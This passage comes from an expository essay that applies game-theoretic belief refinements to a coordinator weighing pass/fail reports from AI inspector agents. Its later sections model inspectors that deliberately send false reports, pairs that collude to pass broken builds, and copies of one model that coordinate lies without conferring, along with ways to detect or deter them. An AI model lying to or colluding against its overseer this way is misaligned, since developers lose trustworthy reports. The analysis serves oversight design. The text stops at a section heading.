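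Milchtaich acknowledges that an explanation with two deviators may seem more strained than one with a single deviator, but deliberately takes no position on this. The unprejudiced-beliefs rule favors the explanation with a single deviator, so the two rules give different results in the running example.

Strongly consistent beliefs are related to Kreps and Wilson's consistent ones by a result that holds at every information set:

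strongly consistent beliefs ⊆ consistent beliefs ⊆ convex hull of the strongly consistent beliefs

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and the *convex hull* is the set of all weighted averages.

Milchtaich proves the left-hand part by constructing trembles in which each of the *n* actions in a minimally sufficient set has probability e, and every other excluded action has a probability of about e to the power *n* + 1. The *n* actions then occur together with probability of about e to the power *n*. Any explanation that uses an action from outside the set is rarer by at least a factor of e, so its relative probability goes to zero as e does. For the set with A's and B's false passes, A and B tremble at rate e and C at rate e³. These are the rates that made the coordinator certain of a broken build in the earlier table.

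The right-hand part restates the earlier point that consistent beliefs mix only explanations that contain no superfluous deviations. Situations that depend on the same minimally sufficient set also depend on the same trembles, which cancel when we compare those situations. The trembles can therefore affect only how much weight each explanation gets.

When the messages are pass, pass, fail, the consistent beliefs fill the whole convex hull of the strongly consistent beliefs. In the earlier example with four players and two unidentified deviators, they fill only part of it, because the product rule excludes many weighted averages of the six strongly consistent beliefs.

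Milchtaich looks for behaviour that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of belief. In an *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, each player's action must be optimal under every strongly consistent belief. After pass, pass, fail, the coordinator has no such action, because it should merge if C was wrong and hold if A and B were wrong. In such cases, Milchtaich allows a solution to leave some actions unspecified. This accurately reflects what the structure of the game can show, but a working coordinator has to act, and to choose well it needs to know how often its inspectors fail.

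Strongly consistent beliefs can also prevent a player from assuming that others will follow the equilibrium after a deviation. In an example by Kreps and Ramey, chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and nobody learns the order. In equilibrium, players 1 and 3 each quit, which ends the game, so player 2 should never get to move. If player 2 does get a turn, either player 1 or player 3 has failed to quit. If player 2 considers both possible, a single strategy profile can produce this belief only if players 1 and 3 both have some probability of continuing, so player 2 can no longer assume that the next player will quit.

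Under a strongly consistent belief, a receiver attributes the deviation to one particular player, which avoids the conflict. Milchtaich proves that such beliefs never force a receiver to expect further deviations. But the conflict arises only if a single strategy profile has to account for all of player 2's uncertainty. Otherwise, player 2 can be unsure which of two explanations is true even though each contains only one deviator.

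Leaving out unnecessary deviations is the right policy if each extra deviation remains unlikely once the necessary ones have happened. Suppose a monitor learns only that at least one of two inspectors, A and B, missed a deadline. The minimal explanations are that only A was late and that only B was late. But if both inspectors run on the same server, an outage delays both, so the most probable explanation may be that both were late.

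### What counts as one deviation

In the games of Vida and colleagues, each sender sends one signal, so the number of deviations equals the number of deviators. The two numbers can differ in a pipeline where sources send several messages. Suppose C runs three tests and files a separate "fail" for each, while A and B send one "pass" each. If the build is sound, one source has sent three false reports. If it is broken, two sources have sent one false report each. A coordinator that assumes the fewest deviating sources concludes that the build is sound, while one that assumes the fewest false reports concludes that it is broken.

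If C's three tests run in one environment, a single fault there would explain all three false fails, so counting sources seems better here. But if A and B run on one model, a single defect in that model would also explain both false passes, and a coordinator that counts causes has a tie. The coordinator therefore can't count deviations properly until it knows which failures share a cause, and once it knows that, it does better to use the probabilities of those causes than their number.

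### One odd instruction and two recipients

So far several sources have reported to one receiver. Now suppose an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, sends private instructions to two coding agents, D and E. Each writes half of a program, and the halves fit together only if both agents use the same version of a shared interface. Both expect "version 1", but D receives "version 2" and has to guess what E received.

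Only one source is involved, so counting deviators does not help. Economists have a close parallel in contracts between a supplier and several retailers, where each retailer sees its own offer but not its competitors' offers. As Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information*, recount, McAfee and Schwartz proposed three possible rules in 1994:

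- *Passive beliefs*, introduced earlier: the receiver believes that everyone else got the expected message.
- *Symmetric beliefs*: the receiver believes that everyone else got the same unexpected message.
- *Wary beliefs*: the receiver believes that the source sent everyone else whatever was best for the source, given the message that the receiver itself got.

If D holds passive beliefs, it should ignore its instruction and use version 1, because it expects E to use version 1. With symmetric beliefs, it should use version 2. With wary beliefs, D has to consider the orchestrator's goal. If the goal is a working program, the orchestrator would have moved E to version 2 as well, but if the goal is to compare the two versions, it would have left E on version 1.

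Each rule suits a different kind of failure. Passive beliefs suit a slip in writing or delivering D's instruction. Symmetric beliefs are right if something went wrong before the orchestrator wrote either instruction, for example if it misread the plan. They treat the odd instruction as the result of a fault that affects several messages from the same source. Wary beliefs are right only if the orchestrator changed the instruction on purpose and was competent enough to adjust E's instruction accordingly, and if D knows the orchestrator's aims. Eguia and colleagues observe that even wary beliefs do not explain why the source deviated.

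If an orchestrator is prone to more than one of these failures, the right belief lies between those the rules prescribe. For example, if it makes a slip in D's instruction three times as often as it misreads the plan in this way, D should believe with probability three quarters that E received version 1, whereas passive beliefs would set that probability to 1 and symmetric beliefs would set it to 0.

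Kreps and Wilson's consistency gives different answers depending on how one models the orchestrator:

- If it chooses both instructions in one move, "version 2 for D only" and "version 2 for both" are separate actions with separate trembles, so D may believe anything.
- If two components of the orchestrator each send one instruction and tremble independently, two odd instructions are far rarer than one, and D must hold passive beliefs.
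- If the orchestrator instructs D first and then E, remembering what it told D, only the instruction to D has to be a deviation. D must then believe that the orchestrator followed its strategy in instructing E. Sequential rationality requires that strategy to be the best one available after D has been told "version 2", so D's belief is the wary one.

For an orchestrator built on a language model, whether an error stays isolated depends partly on how the system is engineered. If the model writes both instructions in one pass, D's instruction is in its context when it writes E's, so an error in the first may carry over into the second. If separate calls to the model produce the two instructions from the same plan, an error in writing one does not affect the other, but an error in the plan affects both.

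Economists have used passive beliefs more than the alternatives, though often with reservations. Rey and Tirole, who defend them for one model, concede that they are much less appealing when retailers compete on price, because a change in one retailer's contract can then alter what the supplier wants from the other. A supplier that deviates on purpose would therefore change both contracts together, but a retailer with passive beliefs would not expect this. Wary beliefs allow for such joint changes, but few economists besides Rey and Vergé (2004) have adopted them. McAfee and Schwartz themselves called symmetric beliefs "not very compelling".

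### Testing the three rules

Eguia and colleagues use an example with one supplier and two retailers to show how much depends on the choice of rule. The supplier offers each retailer either a low price of 7 or a high price, say 15.3. Each retailer can buy up to three units, and the more they buy in total, the less consumers pay per unit. In one equilibrium, the supplier offers both retailers the low price and each buys two units.

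Suppose a retailer in this equilibrium unexpectedly gets the high price and considers buying one unit. If the other retailer got the low price, it will buy two units, consumers will pay 15 per unit, and the first retailer will lose 0.3. If the other retailer also got the high price, it will buy nothing, consumers will pay 21, and the first retailer will gain 5.7. The first retailer should therefore refuse only if it believes the probability that the other got the high price is 5% or less. If it would accept, the supplier would do better by charging the high price, and the equilibrium would fail. The equilibrium therefore holds under passive beliefs, which set this probability at zero, but not under symmetric beliefs, which set it at one.

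In another equilibrium, the supplier offers both retailers the high price and each buys one unit. This equilibrium holds if a retailer that unexpectedly gets the low price buys two units rather than three, which is its best choice as long as it thinks there is at most a 50% chance that the other retailer still faces the high price. This time, symmetric beliefs support the equilibrium and passive beliefs rule it out. Wary beliefs give the same predictions as passive ones in this example.

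These predictions don't depend on how high the high price is, but Eguia and colleagues think they should. If the high price is 19.8, a retailer that expected the low price would gain 1.2 by accepting if the other retailer also got the high price, and lose 4.8 if not. It should therefore refuse unless it puts the probability that the other also got the high price above 80%. The low-price equilibrium then survives under a much wider range of beliefs than before. Eguia and colleagues propose selecting the equilibrium that the largest set of beliefs supports, which is the high-price equilibrium when the high price is 15.3 and the low-price equilibrium when it is 19.8.

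A laboratory experiment compared the criteria by having groups of participants play a contracting game of this type under several treatments. Overall, 74% of groups played an equilibrium. Of these groups, 94% played the equilibrium that the largest set of beliefs supports, 54% played the one that passive or wary beliefs select, and 46% played the one that symmetric beliefs select.

The overall figures for passive and symmetric beliefs are hard to interpret by themselves because they depend on how many groups played under each treatment. The differences between treatments are more informative. Play changed with the treatment as the new criterion predicted, and contrary to the predictions of all three older rules. Eguia and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001), in which neither passive nor symmetric beliefs fitted the data.

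Eguia and colleagues observed participants' actions but did not investigate their beliefs, so the experiment does not show that anyone compared sets of beliefs. D could not use their criterion to work out what E received either, since it predicts only actions. They recommend it as a second-best option when a researcher has no clear basis for a theory of how players form beliefs. A log of the orchestrator's past errors, showing how often an odd instruction went to one agent and how often to both, would give D such a basis.

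## Whether one deviation predicts another

Suppose C reports "fail" on a build that turns out to be sound. Tomorrow C will inspect another build, and the coordinator must decide how much to trust it. Under sequential rationality, the coordinator plans as if C will follow its expected strategy from now on. Selten's trembles fit this assumption because they are independent across a player's successive moves as well as across players, so a slip today does not change the small chance of a slip tomorrow.

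### Explaining a surprise with a single strategy profile

A surprised player can conclude that it was wrong about the others' strategies, look for a strategy profile that would have made the surprise possible, and use Bayes' rule to derive a belief from that profile. A belief is *structurally consistent* if a single profile produces it in this way. Kreps and Wilson claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent, but Kreps and Ramey gave a counterexample.

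Suppose a parent hears giggling from the twins' room and believes that exactly one girl giggled, with each equally likely. This belief is consistent, since equal trembles support it. But any profile in which either girl may giggle also gives some probability to both giggling, so no single profile produces the belief.

Kreps and Ramey's own definition is stricter because it also concerns the future. As Milchtaich presents it, a belief at an information set is structurally consistent with the equilibrium profile σ if there is another profile σ′ such that:

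1. σ′ reaches the information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule applied to σ′ gives the belief, and
2. σ′ agrees with σ at that information set and wherever play can go from there.

The player may thus revise its view of what the others have done, but not of what they will do.

### The game with a hidden order of moves

Kreps and Ramey's game, in which the players do not know whether they move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, shows how these two demands can collide. The two orders are equally likely. If the first mover continues instead of quitting, player 2 can bet on either order or pass. If it passes, the remaining player moves last. An earlier draft of Milchtaich's paper gives payoffs for the game:

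| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first mover quits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 bets on the right order | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 bets on the wrong order | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 passes | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Players 1 and 3 quit in every equilibrium. Each gets 1 by quitting and 3 if player 2 bets wrongly, so they will keep quitting only if player 2 places each bet with probability at most one third. Player 2 must therefore pass at least a third of the time.

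Player 2 should pass only if it gives each order a probability between one third and two thirds, because a bet on an order with probability *p* pays 3*p* on average and passing pays 2. To justify passing, player 2 must therefore give a probability of at least one third to player 1 having continued, and the same to player 3 having continued.

A single profile can explain this belief only if the player still to move also has some chance of deviating, but that chance can be very small. If players 1 and 3 each continue one time in a hundred, player 2 considers the two orders equally likely and assigns only a 1% probability to another deviation. The example proves that two assumptions of the theory are incompatible, but player 2 loses nothing by making both, because the last move in this game does not change the payoffs.

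### Averaging explanations

Kreps and Ramey's repair lets a belief be a weighted average, or *convex combination*, of several conjectures. Player 2 can put half the weight on "player 1 continued, and player 3 will quit" and half on "player 3 continued, and player 1 will quit". Neither conjecture contains a future deviation. They proved that every consistent belief is a convex combination of structurally consistent ones.

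The drawback is that the two strategies are no longer independent, because in player 2's average, player 1 is a deviator exactly when player 3 is not. Kreps and Ramey point out that such correlation arises naturally if no action really has zero probability. Suppose each twin giggles on one night in a hundred, independently of the other. Once the parent hears giggling, the chance that the second girl giggled is about 50%. If the parent then learns that the first girl did, that chance drops back to 1%. The girls still behave independently, but once the parent has heard giggling, information about one girl is relevant to the other.

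Kreps and Ramey argued that if a theory allows this correlation, other kinds may be just as reasonable, including some that consistency forbids. In their view, all forms of "correlation should be considered, depending on the context".

Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, argues that the averaging preserves independence. By his definition, information about one opponent's strategy must not change the conditional probabilities of another's, even after an event that had probability zero. The parent's belief that exactly one twin giggled meets this condition. If the parent also had to explain the noise with a single profile, they would have to be certain which twin giggled, although nothing distinguishes the two.

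Structural consistency can also be too lenient. Suppose a receiver sees that B has deviated but cannot see what A did. Some strategy profile in which both deviate will explain this, so the original form of the test lets the receiver believe that A deviated too. Under Battigalli's independence condition, B's deviation is no evidence about A, so the receiver cannot draw that conclusion from it. Battigalli nevertheless calls his condition a benchmark rather than a rule for all beliefs, and finds Kreps and Ramey's case for correlation after a deviation "quite convincing".

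Averaging restores the assumption that everybody returns to the expected strategy, but does not justify it. The coordinator can attribute today's false report to C and still expect a perfect report tomorrow, whatever caused the error.

### Deviations that reveal a type

In other models, chance decides before the game begins whether each player is rational or a *behavioural type*, which follows a fixed plan regardless of its payoffs. A deviation is then evidence of the player's type, which stays the same throughout the game. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson used this idea in 1982 to explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. If there is a small chance that a player reciprocates cooperation by habit, a selfish player can gain by imitating that habit until shortly before the end.

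A player may also deviate because its payoffs are not what others assumed. In 1988, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine studied how robust refined equilibrium concepts are when players allow a small chance of this. For instance, an inspector that gains from stopping merges may deliberately report "fail". The coordinator may take the report for a mistake, but the inspector will have the same reason to report "fail" again.

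The possibility that a player is of a special type can affect play even when nobody is of that type. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, considers a small chance that one player can make only one particular move. An unconstrained player can pretend to have this limitation, and the others will coordinate with that player.

Dilmé uses a game of Reny's to show how much depends on whether a deviation is a slip or a sign of the player's type. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or go on. If player 1 goes on, player 2 can stop, which gives both a payoff of 1, or go on. If player 2 also goes on, player 1 chooses between a payoff of 3 for both and 0 for both.

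If deviations are independent slips, player 2 expects player 1 to choose 3 at the end, whatever happened before, so player 2 goes on, and so does player 1. Suppose instead that rare behavioural types exist and that the most common one goes on at first and then chooses 0. If a rational player 1 stops at once, player 2 gets a turn only when facing a behavioural type. Going on would pay player 2 more than stopping only if the chance of player 1 choosing 3 at the end were above one third, so player 2 stops. A rational player 1 foresees this and stops at once, and both get 2. The outcome in which both get 3 also remains possible.

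Dilmé proves that equilibria of this kind have the same outcomes as Reny's *weakly sequential equilibria*, which do not require a player to act optimally at information sets that its own strategy rules out. Other players therefore need not expect optimal play from someone who has already deviated, but they still expect it from those who have not. Errors are no longer assumed to be isolated over time, but they are still assumed to be isolated across sources.

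### Updating on one error

For a receiver, the difference between the two views is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a source is faulty with probability 1%. A faulty source errs half the time and a sound one errs 1% of the time. After one observed error, Bayes' rule gives:

P(faulty | one error) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After two errors, the probability that the source is faulty is about 96%. The chance that its next report is wrong starts at 1.5%, rises to 17% after one error and reaches 48% after two. Correct reports restore trust more slowly than errors reduce it, since each correct report only halves the odds that the source is faulty. After a single error, it takes six correct reports to bring the probability of a faulty source back below 1%.

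This can change what the coordinator should do. Suppose A and B are sources of this kind, C's error rate is known to be 1%, and A and B report pass while C reports fail. If A and B have no record yet, the chance that the build is broken is about one in 400. If each has one past error and nothing else on record, the chance is about one in three, and the coordinator should hold the build, whereas a coordinator that treated those errors as isolated would merge it.

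### Repeated errors in language models

A language model's weights and standing instructions are something like a type, because they persist from one call to the next. The model also has something like a tremble, since its words are sampled randomly each time. If errors came mainly from the sampling, asking the same question again would usually produce a correct answer or at least a different mistake.

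In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 24 independent answers to each problem from two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. On a mathematics benchmark and two programming benchmarks, between 41% and 78% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier mistake on the same problem. A repeat meant the same final answer in mathematics and the same output from the failed tests in programming. The percentages are high partly because a late answer has up to 23 earlier ones to match.

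Althoubi (2026) avoids this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by estimating the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to a problem match. He took eight samples per problem from Qwen3 models of two sizes, with step-by-step reasoning on or off and the weights unchanged.

| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics (three benchmarks) | 0.10–0.38 | 0.19–0.59 |
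| Multiple choice (two benchmarks) | 0.59–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |

On the benchmark with four options, two wrong answers would match only a third of the time if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons, although it also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. When a reasoning model errs, a second attempt is thus more likely to yield the same wrong answer than it would be without reasoning.

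Rewording a question does not always correct a model's error. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 people who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 28% of the questions on a graduate-level science test produced a confident error for every person who tried them. A confident error meant that at least 80% of the samples agreed but at most 30% were correct. For the smaller models in the same family, the share was between 8% and 15%. Typically only two or three people tried each question, so other wordings might have worked.

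An obvious response to pass, pass, fail is to ask C again, and these results affect how much that helps. Suppose each inspector errs on 1% of builds and C reports "fail" every time. If C's errors were independent between calls, a second "fail" would raise the chance that the build is broken from one in 900 to one in ten, and a third would raise it to 92%. The coordinator would then hold the build because of C's repeated reports, even though A and B had passed it. But if C repeats an error on the same build half the time, the chance is still below half a percent after three fails, because the repetition mostly shows that C answers consistently.

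A wrong answer in the context also makes a model more likely to repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues showed models their own previous wrong answer and asked them to check it, without revealing whether it was right. The models repeated the mistake 47% to 85% of the time, 1.8 to 4.5 times as often as in independent samples for the same problems. Telling them that the answer was wrong, with details of the failed tests for programming, lowered the range to 27% to 61%. Giving this feedback without showing the wrong answer reduced repeats further in most cases, such as from 52% to 12% for Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

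An error in the context can also lead to different errors later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the number of mistakes in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of past mistakes rose, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*, which also occurred in larger models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that the effect disappears when models reason before answering. If so, a reasoning model's remaining errors would come from its weights and instructions, and clearing the context does not remove those.

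For a language model, the "type" is often specific to a question or a conversation. If C has misjudged a build, the coordinator should expect it to misjudge the same build again, and should start C with a fresh context before asking about another one. How far the error should lower the coordinator's trust in C's report on tomorrow's build depends on how similar the builds are and how much evidence it already has about C. If C has made ten errors on a thousand varied builds, an eleventh should barely change that trust, because a source that errs half the time could not have produced that record. If C's developers changed its model or instructions yesterday, the old record may no longer apply, and the coordinator should treat a single error more like the one in the 34% calculation.

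## Deliberate and coordinated deviations

So far the coordinator has attributed false reports to slips, faults or fixed habits. An inspector may also send a false report because it expects to gain from it. The coordinator can then consider who stood to gain if the build was merged or held.

### Who would gain from a false report?

Cho and Kreps made a rule out of this question, the *intuitive criterion*, in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). It applies to games with one sender, whose private information theorists call its *type*. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, breaks the test of an equilibrium into two steps:

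1. Find the types that could do at least as well by sending the unexpected message as they do in equilibrium, given the most favourable response that some belief of the receiver would justify.
2. Suppose the receiver attributes the message only to those types. If one of them would then gain even from the least favourable justifiable response, the equilibrium fails.

In *Lecture 3*, Wolitzky (2024) describes the sender as implicitly arguing that it is one of the types that could gain from the message, because otherwise it would have no reason to send it.

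In the build example, the inspectors' private information is whether the build is sound. Suppose a false report costs its sender a little, because the developers audit some reports. The coordinator can then apply the first step to each inspector after pass, pass, fail, and the result depends on what the inspectors want:

| What the inspectors want | False reports that could pay | Belief |
|---|---|---|
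| A and B want merges, C is neutral | false passes by A and B | broken |
| C wants holds, A and B are neutral | a false fail by C | sound |
| A and B want merges, C wants holds | both kinds | undecided |
| All three are neutral | neither kind | undecided |

In the first row, the coordinator blames two sources, although one could explain the reports. It can therefore reach opposite decisions depending on whether it counts deviators or considers their motives.

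The reasoning in that row also undermines itself. If the coordinator holds the build, A and B gain nothing by sending false passes. If they foresee this, they won't send any, so when the reports arrive anyway, an honest mistake by C is again a good explanation.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised a related objection to the intuitive criterion, which Zeng illustrates with a job market. Workers have productivity 1 (the low type) or 2 (the high type), and firms pay them their expected productivity. Education has no use except as a signal, and a given amount costs low-type workers twice as much. Suppose only 1% of workers are low types. If nobody gets an education, everybody earns 1.99. But a high-type worker could get slightly more than 0.01 units of education, which would cost a low-type worker more than the raise from 1.99 to 2. Under the criterion, firms must then conclude that this worker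 is a high type, so the equilibrium without education fails.

Once high types get educated, however, firms will assume that a worker without education is a low type and pay 1. Low types then want to imitate the high types, who must get a full unit of education to distinguish themselves. High types receive 1.5 after the cost of education and low types receive 1, so both are worse off than before. The criterion changes the meaning of the unexpected message but not that of the expected one. Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion "is not completely intuitive".

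Wolitzky describes newer approaches that avoid the objection. In some, players learn from experience, and unexpected messages gain meaning because players sometimes send them while learning. A coordinator with a log of past contradictions could interpret new ones in a similar way.

### Forward induction with several sources

The intuitive criterion is a weak form of *forward induction*, the principle that a player should explain a surprise by actions that could have been worth taking. More exactly, the player considers only strategies that are best replies in some equilibrium with the same outcome. With several sources, forward induction still allows strange explanations.

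In the price example of Vida and colleagues, the newcomer saw firm 1 charge 2.95 and firm 2 charge 2.9, which is firm 2's normal price when costs are high. Forward induction still allows the newcomer to believe that costs are low and that both firms have deviated from 2, because it tests each firm separately. Firm 1 alone would break even at 2.95 if the newcomer entered with about 55% of full effort, and firm 2 alone would break even at 2.9 if that effort were about 60%. Each price could therefore have been worth charging, so the newcomer may believe that both firms deviated, even though each calculation assumes that the other firm did not.

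Applying the test again rules out this explanation. A high-cost firm 1 could never gain by charging 2, so if the newcomer sees prices of 2 and 2.9, it should infer low costs and enter at full strength. A low-cost firm 2 would then lose by charging 2.9, so prices of 2.95 and 2.9 must come from high-cost firms.

In the build example, the same repetition rules out too much. In the first row of the table, A and B want merges and C is neutral. If A alone passes a broken build, the coordinator receives pass, fail, fail. Neither B nor C could gain from a false fail, so the coordinator infers that the build is broken and holds it. A therefore never gains from a lone false pass, and neither does B. This second round leaves no explanation for pass, pass, fail. But if the coordinator merges whenever two of the three inspectors report a pass, A and B could still gain by lying together. The test misses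 this possibility because it checks each source's incentives separately.

The example of the two firms shows how much sources can gain by deviating together. In the equilibrium where prices are 2 for low costs and 3 for high costs, two low-cost firms each earn 2. If only one of them charged 3, its payoff would fall to 1. If both did, the newcomer would take them for high-cost firms and stay out, and each would earn 6. Vida and colleagues note that senders who collude in this way act like a single sender, so truthful signals may no longer be an equilibrium. The newcomer also sees two prices of 3 in equilibrium when costs are high, so a deviation that includes every source produces no off-path message.

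### Why independent trembles cannot express a plot

Kreps and Wilson's trembles allow a belief that puts all the blame on A and B, as the earlier table of error rates showed. But because the trembles are independent, they also imply that A and B err alone far more often than together. If both pass one broken build in a hundred, and they err independently and equally often, then each passes one in ten, and exactly one of them passes 18 in a hundred. If A and B were conspiring, neither would have a reason to lie without the other, so they would pass broken builds together more often than alone, and might never do so alone.

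Correlated trembles remove this restriction by giving the joint mistake its own probability. Let *k* be the probability that A and B both pass a broken build, and *c* the probability that C fails a sound one. As both shrink, the coordinator's belief that the build is broken is 0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9c). This is the formula for the corrupted test log with *k* in place of *n*.

Theorists disagree about what *k* may be. Several of their proposals concern games in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and Kline, Huang and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, compare them. Carried over to the inspectors, they amount to the following:

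- Dhillon and Mertens (1996) require independent mistakes, so *k* is the product of A's and B's separate error rates.
- Myerson (1986) allows joint mistakes but makes those of larger groups much less likely than those of smaller ones. *k* is then negligible next to *c*, and the coordinator blames C.
- Kline and colleagues leave *k* free but require all players to derive their beliefs from the same perturbed distribution.
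- Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, also leave *k* free and let each player have a different distribution in mind. They call the resulting concept *c-perfection*.

Kline and colleagues perturb the mediator's recommendations rather than the players' actions. One can read this as noise in the device that coordinates the players, who then follow their instructions. If an orchestrator wrongly told inspectors A and B to approve a build, they would deviate jointly even though neither had made a mistake.

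Not all theories that combine correlation with trembles allow joint mistakes. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) lets a mediator's recommendations to different players be correlated, but each player trembles independently at each information set. The probability that two players both ignore their recommendations therefore still contains the product of two small probabilities. The model could represent a plot only if the mediator recommended it with positive probability, which would make the plot part of the expected play.

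### Giving the plot a prior probability

One can also add a chance move at the start of the game that decides whether A and B are compromised. Fudenberg and colleagues call the extended game an *elaboration*. Chance picks one of several versions of the original game. The versions have the same rules but may have different payoffs, and the original version has a probability close to one.

In one of their examples, player 3 has a safe option that is never the best choice if players 1 and 2 act independently. The example then adds a very small chance that players 1 and 2 have payoffs that lead them to match each other's moves. Player 1 makes an unexpected move that only a player with those payoffs would make. Player 3 is now certain of a possibility that was negligible before the game, and takes the safe option because the other two will match.

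Fudenberg and colleagues proved that correlated trembles and chance moves justify essentially the same outcomes in equilibria where nobody randomises. For each combination of deviations, they add a version of the game in which the deviators want to act that way, and set its probability to match the tremble's.

The difference is that a chance move with positive probability, like the corrupted test log, leaves nothing off the path. Suppose that compromised inspectors A and B pass every build, and that all inspectors otherwise err independently on 1% of builds. Bayes' rule then gives the coordinator's belief directly:

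| Prior probability that A and B are compromised | Probability of a broken build after pass, pass, fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 2.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 53% |

What the coordinator should believe after an impossible message now depends on how often such pairs of inspectors are compromised. It should hold the build if the prior probability of compromise is above about 2.2%.

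The same prior also determines what the coordinator should believe about A and B afterwards. If the prior probability that they are compromised is 1%, a single contradiction raises it to 11%. If the build then turns out to be broken, the probability rises to about 99%, because two independent oversights are so rare. If the build is sound, the probability falls back to about 1%.

These figures assume that compromised inspectors lie whenever a build is broken, but clever ones would consider how the coordinator will respond. Suppose the prior is 10%. If A and B always lied, the coordinator would hold after every contradiction, and even a small downside to lying would deter them. If they never lied, a contradiction would almost always be C's mistake, so the coordinator would merge and lying would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, compromised inspectors lie on about 22% of broken builds.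 The coordinator's belief after a contradiction is then exactly at its 20% threshold, so it sometimes merges and sometimes holds. Once the prior is above 2.2%, raising it further no longer raises that belief, as long as the conspirators anticipate the coordinator's response.

### Can one choose any prior?

One objection is that a theorist can justify any belief by inventing a suitable chance move. Fudenberg and colleagues proved a strong version of this, showing that every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, however implausible, survives if players have the right small doubts about one another's payoffs. In their proof, each player has a small chance of being "crazy" and following an arbitrary strategy, and sane players want to stick to the equilibrium if anybody else is crazy.

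That proof relies on an unusual kind of doubt, in which one player's payoffs depend on whether another player is crazy. Fewer equilibria survive if each player knows its own payoffs and the players' types are independent. More survive if types may be correlated, which is the relevant case for a plot. Restrictions on who can know what therefore narrow the possibilities somewhat, but they do not determine how likely a plot is.

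The objection is weaker for the coordinator than for a theorist who wants a unique prediction. Trembles gave the coordinator just as much freedom, since *k* could be any multiple of *c* and no observation could show that one multiple was wrong. The coordinator can check a prior's consequences, however. If A and B have judged about 135 broken builds without both passing the same one, the coordinator can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.2% of broken builds get a pass from both. Such a record would justify merging after pass, pass, fail, unless the inspectors have changed or have been waiting for a build that matters more to them.

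### Sources that can confer

A coordinator can also try to make a plot unprofitable. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) studies how a receiver should consult senders who know which of two actions is right but may lie, when larger lies carry larger penalties. Vaccari looks for arrangements in which the senders always tell the truth.

Suppose each inspector reports a quality score, a build deserves merging if its true score is at least zero, and all inspectors want every build merged. A single inspector would sometimes inflate its score. With several, the coordinator can question each in private and hold the build unless all the scores agree. An inspector then gains nothing by inflating its score alone, so none can do better than tell the truth if the others do.

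This works only if the inspectors cannot confer. If they can talk beforehand and a build's true score is −1, they can agree to report +1. As long as each inspector loses less by lying than it gains from the merge, none has a reason to break the agreement, because doing so would cause a hold. Consulting the inspectors one at a time in public does not help if they all want the same thing, because each can see that the earlier ones kept to the plan.

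Vaccari finds that only one simple arrangement is both truthful and collusion-proof. It needs two senders with opposed interests who report publicly, one after the other. Suppose A wants merges, C wants holds, and A speaks first. If A reports a negative score, the coordinator holds. If A reports a positive score, the coordinator merges unless C reports a score so low that C would lose more by faking it on a sound build than it would gain from a hold. C will send such a report if the build is broken, so A gains nothing by lying. In a software pipeline, C's report might be a failing test that the coordinator can run itself.

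A and C must speak in turn, but either may go first. If they reported privately and at the same time, the coordinator would have to side with one of them when their scores differed slightly, and that inspector could profit from a small lie. When they speak in turn, C can respond to a false claim by A. The two never disagree in equilibrium, so the rule about who must prove what concerns only off-path beliefs.

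Opposed inspectors cannot collude in this model because no agreement makes both better off. They might be able to if A could pay C to stay silent. The model also assumes that both inspectors know the true state of the build. If they can make mistakes, A may pass a broken build in good faith, and C may suspect a defect without being able to prove it. The coordinator would then merge, although it ought to give C's suspicion some weight.

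### Copies that need not confer

Private consultation can also fail when no messages pass between the sources. The agreement to report +1 works because each inspector expects the others to keep to it, and inspectors can form that expectation without talking. If A and B are copies of one model with the same instructions and the same reward for merges, each may arrive at the same lie and can predict that the other will too. Fudenberg and colleagues, writing about people, suggested that players might have "links" in their past, such as the same school or similar teachers. Knowing one player's payoffs then gives some information about another's.

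Both cases are coordinated deception, but the remedies differ. Cutting the connection between A and B stops a plot that depends on messages, and a log of their conversation may reveal it. Neither measure helps when the coordination comes from identical incentives, but replacing B with a different model or rewarding it differently might.

Agents that confer may also produce a different pattern of lies from copies that cannot. Suppose A and B each lie on half of all broken builds. If they confer, they can choose the same half and never lie alone. If they are copies that cannot confer, and each decides independently at random, they both lie on a quarter of broken builds and exactly one lies on half. A coordinator that finds many lone false passes therefore cannot conclude that A and B have nothing in common. If the copies respond to the same feature of a build instead of deciding at random,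 their lies will coincide as closely as if they had conferred.

### One actor behind several sources

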